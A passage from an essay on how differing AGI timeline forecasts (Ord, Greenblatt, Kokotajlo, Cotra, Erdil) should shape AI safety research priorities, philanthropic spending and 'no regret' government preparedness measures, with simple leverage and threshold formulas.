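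A shorter delay can also reverse a decision if the project is useless without a large, slow investment. Ord's example, in his conversation with Wiblin, is whether Europe should build its own alternative to American AI. He sees no point in trying if transformative AI is two years away, but if it is ten years away, building an alternative could be the most important thing to do.

### When effort counts for more in early worlds

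Many people who worry about AI give extra weight to the possibility that it arrives early. They call the reason "leverage", meaning how much good the same effort does in one scenario compared with another. If effort is k times as valuable in worlds where AGI arrives by 2035, and a forecaster gives those worlds a probability of p, their share of the total value is

share = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

| Value of effort in early worlds compared with late ones | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
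|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 68% | 23% | 4% |
| Equal | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 3 times | 95% | 73% | 28% |
| 8 times | 98% | 88% | 51% |

Leverage of 3 moves everyone towards early preparation, but it only narrows the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil from 75 points to 67. Leverage multiplies every forecaster's odds by the same factor, so the ratio between any two forecasters' odds doesn't change. On Erdil's forecast, leverage would have to be nearly 8 for half the value to lie in early worlds.

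The effect on a budget depends on how quickly extra spending becomes less useful. If every dollar did as much good as the last, each forecaster would put the whole budget into whichever group of worlds had more than half the value. Tripling the leverage of early effort would then change only Cotra's choice. With logarithmic returns, where each doubling of spending on a group adds as much value as the last, the best split matches the shares in the table. Cotra would spend 73% on early worlds and 27% on late ones.

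Those shares describe how the whole field should divide its resources, so an individual has to consider where the field falls short of them. If Cotra's 73% were right and the field already devoted 90% to early arrival, the next researcher should work on a project that takes longer to pay off. Ord told Wiblin that he wants people to specialise in this way. He accepted that work on short timelines is more concrete, more neglected and aimed at the period when society is least prepared, but he objected to advising everyone to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two.

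### Is AI safety already betting on an early date?

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do much more to prepare for early arrival. He is less sure about people who already work on AI risk. He suspects they are betting on an early date rather than hedging, though he admits it is hard to see everything the field is doing.

He argues for slow work partly because its results compound. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago he didn't know what a colleague meant by "AI governance", and now hundreds of people work in the field.

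Ord also expects the world to be very different if AGI arrives late. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, the leading AI companies may have gone bust, China may make its own advanced chips or have invaded Taiwan, and unemployment may have made AI a central political issue. Plans that depend on today's politicians and companies would lose much of their value. He therefore advises people not to compromise their principles to please whoever is in charge now, and to spend less time on the daily AI news.

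The most substantial reply came from Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, who agreed with many of Ord's points but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. Besides neglect, he gave three reasons to think that work on short timelines achieves more. Less will have changed by the time AGI arrives, so it is easier to choose the right problems. Early arrival is also riskier, and he thought most interventions do more good in riskier worlds. Finally, people think more clearly about situations that are close and concrete. He also expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AGI came late, more so than work aimed at long timelines would if AGI came early.

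Greenblatt gave about a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within five years, while Ord gave a 20% chance to transformative AI, a later milestone. With leverage of 3, early worlds would contain 75% of the value on Greenblatt's figure and 43% on Ord's. With leverage of 4, the share on Ord's figure would be 50%, so he could be persuaded to accept most of Greenblatt's advice without changing his forecast. The size of the leverage therefore matters at least as much to their dispute as the dates.

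Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tries to estimate part of it. The note compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its main point is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is likely to go well:

value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of a future without takeover

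Two researchers each guessed the second factor by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures to reason or bargain well. One got 0.21 for the 2027 scenario and 0.27 for 2035, while the other got 0.044 and 0.068. On those figures, the future is worth 1.29 or 1.54 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

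Both researchers rated the 2045 scenario below the 2035 one, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. The first researcher's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note, but correcting this doesn't change the order. The researchers admit that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

If early work reduced takeover risk three times as much as later work, these estimates would cut its overall leverage from 3 to about 2. That is still an advantage, and the note recommends that experienced researchers and policy people who can start immediately concentrate on the earlier dates. It advises funders to plan for something closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, it tentatively favours 2045, because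 humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes later. Greenblatt said he found this counterargument the most sympathetic, though he wasn't persuaded that such work should take up a large share of the total effort.

The note partly supports his claim about transfer. Researchers who prepare for 2027 can move to other problems if AGI doesn't arrive by then. But supporting politicians early in their careers, reaching school and university students, and building up AI safety research in China all take years, and preparing for 2027 is no substitute for starting them. Someone who replied to Greenblatt also doubted that a focus on short timelines does little harm if AGI comes late. He argued that AI companies use the possibility that AGI is near to justify advancing the technology themselves.

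Another commenter thought Ord was wrong to say that the field already hedges strongly against early arrival. He argued that too much work goes into solving alignment and not enough into gaining time, even though alignment is less likely to be solved the sooner AGI comes. His earlier essay, *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, makes the related argument that many researchers work on problems that would remain even if AI were aligned, but few explain how they could finish in time if timelines are short. It proposes alternatives, including pausing frontier AI, or first building human-level assistants and using them on the remaining problems.

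Ord and this commenter could both be right. A field can put most of its effort into preparing for AGI to arrive early and still choose projects that would be useless if it did. Counting how many people "work on short timelines" wouldn't show whether that is happening.

### Funders who agree about the date

One of the sharpest disputes among funders in 2026 was between people who both expected AGI soon. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson discussed whether large donors should invest now and do most of their giving once AI is rapidly improving itself. MacAskill thinks investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then. Donors could also hire huge numbers of AI workers, which would end the shortage of good staff that keeps charities from growing quickly. On this view, AGI is the best time to spend rather than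 a deadline for spending. He worries that the argument would fail if giving well depends on slow real-world experience, and he thinks it is much weaker for small donors.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that MacAskill's draft suggested a large donor might give away 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks it should be 30–50%, mainly because other donors are invested in AI too. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of all the relevant funding this year. If that money grows tenfold, so will the roughly $100 billion a year that she expects to come from people with shares in AI companies, and the donor's $10 billion will be only 1% of $1 trillion. She also thinks charities need years to learn and grow, and that people should spend the money while they still have some control over events. Mowshowitz argued that by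 the time the money had grown, humanity would be dead, would have lost, or would be winning and have plenty of funding.

Learning the exact date of AGI wouldn't end this argument. Carol N thinks much of it comes from MacAskill's view that good futures vary enormously in value, which makes steering towards the best ones more important to him than preventing extinction.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives shorter timelines as one reason for the increase and the time that organisations need to grow as another. One Coefficient Giving team plans specifically for transformative AI "within the next few years", while the others hedge across a range of dates. Coefficient Giving considers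 most of the work worth doing even if timelines turn out to be long.

A version of the threshold rule applies to funders outside AI. Conrad (2026), who funds alternatives to meat, argues in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that a 25–60% chance of transformative AI within five years should already change which grants these funders make. For instance, if AI speeds up the science of growing meat from cells, regulation may become the main obstacle, which makes work on regulation a better bet now. Conrad gives a wide range because the advice is the same at both ends. One reader found it odd to accept such probabilities and not consider moving into AI safety. Conrad agreed that people should consider it, but expected most to stay where their experience is most useful.

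### Measures that work on any timeline

Recent advice to governments tends to rely on dates five to fifteen years away, and usually assumes only that AGI is plausible by then. The main finding of the workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* is that governments must prepare for a full range of possibilities, including AGI within five years. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. The version published by RAND recommends an official preparedness study, ideally within six months. At a January discussion of AGI risk held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants' timelines varied widely, but several thought the general shift to earlier forecasts strengthened the case for planning early.

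Erdil could accept all of these premises, given his 30% for the full automation of remote work within ten years.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, see "a real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years. They argue that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that governments will have to oversee it somehow, and that the institutions for doing so take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later. In a shorter article that July, Bullock (2026) used a horizon of about 15 years. His examples of how to build that ability include whistleblower protection, reporting requirements for AI companies and better ways of hiring technical experts. He notes that the British government's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

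Some of these measures would be useful even if AGI never came. Let B be the benefit of a measure if AGI doesn't arrive by the chosen date. The threshold then becomes

probability of AGI by that date > (C − B) / (L − B)

If the $50 billion precaution that only Kokotajlo supported would bring $45 billion of benefits even if AGI doesn't arrive, its threshold drops from 50% to 9%, and even Erdil should support it. If those benefits exceed the cost, the precaution is worth taking whatever anyone believes about AGI. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* uses the term "no regret" investments for spending that benefits society whether or not a new risk appears.

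Watney, who heads public policy at Coefficient Giving, likewise prefers policies that are "robustly good across as many timelines as possible". People buy a fire extinguisher, he writes, without expecting their house to burn down. He also wants detailed proposals ready before a shock, because that is when governments tend to make large changes suddenly. The United States created NASA and the research agency DARPA within a year of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik. A prepared proposal can be used after a shock in 2028 or in 2040, if someone keeps it up to date.

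Watney's other reason for flexibility is that advice about AI safety can change. Two or three years ago, he writes, AI safety researchers mostly wanted their research included in training data so that models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that it should be left out, because it can teach models how to evade safeguards. A law that had fixed the earlier advice in place would have been a mistake regardless of when AGI arrives.

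But building government capacity has risks. Bullock concedes that libertarians may expect a government with new powers to invent reasons to use them. A reader of his article pointed out that the US Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can fire the heads of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder for the agency to build up independent expertise. People who expect the new powers to be abused would subtract the damage from B, and for them the measure may no longer be "no regret".

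Governments also have to decide when to use the powers they have built. Campaigners for an indefinite pause on frontier AI argue that their proposal is sound on any timeline too, because it doesn't depend on how advanced AI has become. But a pause gives up the benefits of better AI for as long as it lasts, so it sacrifices far more than a testing centre does. Kokotajlo and Erdil could both support giving a government the power to order a pause, then disagree for years about whether to use it.
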